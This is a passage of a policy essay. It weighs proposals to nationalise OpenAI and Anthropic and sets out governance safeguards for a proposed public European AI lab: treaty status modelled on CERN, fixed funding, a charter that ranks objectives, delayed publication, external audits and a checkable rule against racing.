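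In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, security expert Schneier and his co-author Sanders (2026) suspect that the two companies may never be profitable, because training is expensive, each new model loses its value within months, and competitors give away models that are nearly as good. Schneier and Sanders argue that if investors conclude the same and the companies collapse, the American government should turn them into public agencies. By early December 2026 that had not happened.

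Each company's research and product development would move to something like a national laboratory, supervised by Congress. Its data centres would become utilities with local or regional owners and strict price rules, as with water and electricity. Staff would get civil service pay, and investors and executives would get no bailout. The public models would carry no advertising and use only properly licensed training data. Their developers would aim to make AI useful to society rather than to replace people with artificial general intelligence.

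This would solve several problems that a separate public lab cannot. The agency could get a safety method adopted by putting it straight into models that millions of people already use. Its researchers could examine the training records of frontier models without negotiating for access. The two companies would also stop competing with each other, which Schneier and Sanders expect would save a good deal of energy and money.

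But they would still compete with Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers. Schneier and Sanders partly recognise that civil service pay could drive the best researchers to those rivals. They also note that Congress oversees about 200 billion dollars a year of research and development, but that covers every field of science, and Alphabet alone planned to spend nearly that much on capital projects in 2026. An agency on a normal public budget might fall behind within a year or two, and would then have the same uptake problem as the other public labs.

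Public ownership would increase the political dangers most. The freedom that lets a private company refuse a good safety method also lets it refuse a bad order, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Defense Department. A public agency would have much less room to refuse, because the president could replace its head. The government would also develop the models, test them through CAISI, and be their largest customer. Schneier and Sanders want models "aligned to democratic values", but each new administration would have its own idea of what those are, as the order on ideological neutrality suggests.

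Nationalisation could also worsen the AI race between the United States and China. Juijn and colleagues observe that American politicians already help the country's AI companies because they believe it is racing China. Chinese leaders would find it hard to see a government-owned OpenAI as just a public utility, whatever its charter promised.

Influence is slow and often fails, but its failures are usually limited because somebody else can say no. Ownership makes it easier to carry out good decisions, but it offers less protection from bad ones. A government that has reason to doubt its successors should prefer influence, or at least give the agency strong protection before taking anything over.

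### Safeguards and what they cost

The best-known protection for a public lab against political pressure is a treaty. Chatham House credits CERN's founding convention with insulating it from that pressure in a way that national laboratories cannot match. CERN is an intergovernmental organisation with its own legal immunities, and member states fund it directly. Each state has one vote and two delegates on the council, one for the government and one for the country's scientists. No single government can take control, but CERN has never been entirely free of politics. The council suspended Russia's observer status after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

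Petropoulos and colleagues prefer votes partly weighted by investment, with a supermajority for major decisions. That would encourage large countries to pay but give them more power. If votes were proportional to funding, two countries that provided 40 per cent of the money could together block any decision that needed a two-thirds majority. They could not do so if each of EFAI's seven countries had one vote.

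A treaty takes a lot of time. CERN's founders set up a provisional council in February 1952, and the convention took effect 31 months later. If EFAI's governments began in January 2027 and moved at the same speed, their treaty would take effect in August 2029. Petropoulos and colleagues think this is too slow and point out that EuroHPC, which rests on existing EU law, was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. EFAI could begin as planned while governments negotiate a treaty at the same time, though governments that already control a lab may lose interest in giving up control.

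Fixed funding is quicker to arrange and protects against a different threat, that a minister will cut the budget after an unwelcome result. CERN's members commit for at least seven years, which has helped it build machines that take a decade to finish. Britain's Parliament protected ARIA from abolition for its first ten years, so its leaders could admit that part of Safeguarded AI rested on a mistaken assumption without giving ministers an excuse to close the agency. Long commitments make a bad lab hard to close, though they don't slow research. A good start for EFAI would be for the governments to promise computing time for at least as long as the companies have promised money.

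A charter can protect the founding aim by ranking it above the others. The EU treaties do this for the European Central Bank by making stable prices its primary objective and letting it support other economic policies only if they don't interfere with that. A central banker can therefore cite the law when refusing a finance minister who wants cheaper borrowing. The ranking did not prevent inflation from passing 10 per cent in 2022, but everyone could see that the bank had missed its target. Trustworthiness has no comparable monthly figure, so EFAI's charter would have to settle concrete conflicts in advance. For instance, it could forbid the lab to release a model before its safety tests are complete, even if a member government wants to announce it at a summit. This would delay some launches.

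Freedom to publish makes it harder for governments or partner companies to suppress findings. CERN's convention bars it from military work and requires it to make its results public. In 1993 it gave away the software for the World Wide Web, and companies around the world built on it. An AI lab could not publish everything immediately, because some results would help attackers. It could let researchers publish after a fixed delay, perhaps 90 days, unless a panel that includes outside scientists finds a specific danger. That would slow publication a little, and some companies would refuse to share secrets with the lab. The alternative is to let the sponsor decide, and sponsors are usually slow to publish bad news.

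Outside auditors can notice drift from the lab's mission that insiders no longer see. Petropoulos and colleagues would give this job to the board that checks whether the work fits the mission, publish part of its audits and keep managers from editing them. Audits have exposed problems in existing institutions. The European Court of Auditors found that EuroHPC had recruited only 21 additional people, for a total of 36, because it had too few administrators to hire more and the experts were rare. Publishing such a finding does not fix the shortage, however. Audits can also do harm when they examine every small expense and ignore the large decisions, and Petropoulos and colleagues think added bureaucracy damaged DARPA in its later years. An annual audit of a few strategic questions would take perhaps a few weeks of the lab leaders' time. One question should be how much money and compute went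 to each of the seven requirements.

A rule against racing has the weakest record. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The promise has not visibly slowed OpenAI, partly because OpenAI decides whether a rival is close enough and careful enough. A rule for EFAI would need a trigger that somebody else can check. The lab could promise not to train a model more capable than the best ones on the market until outside examiners had approved its safety plan.

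This rule would not constrain a lab that can spare only a few million chip-hours for any one model, because the lab could not train the kind of model the rule covers. The rule would begin to constrain the lab around 2028, if the gigafactories open and governments offer it much more computing power. By then, ministers who want to win the AI race would have a strong reason to oppose the rule, so the founders should write it into the statutes before the lab opens.
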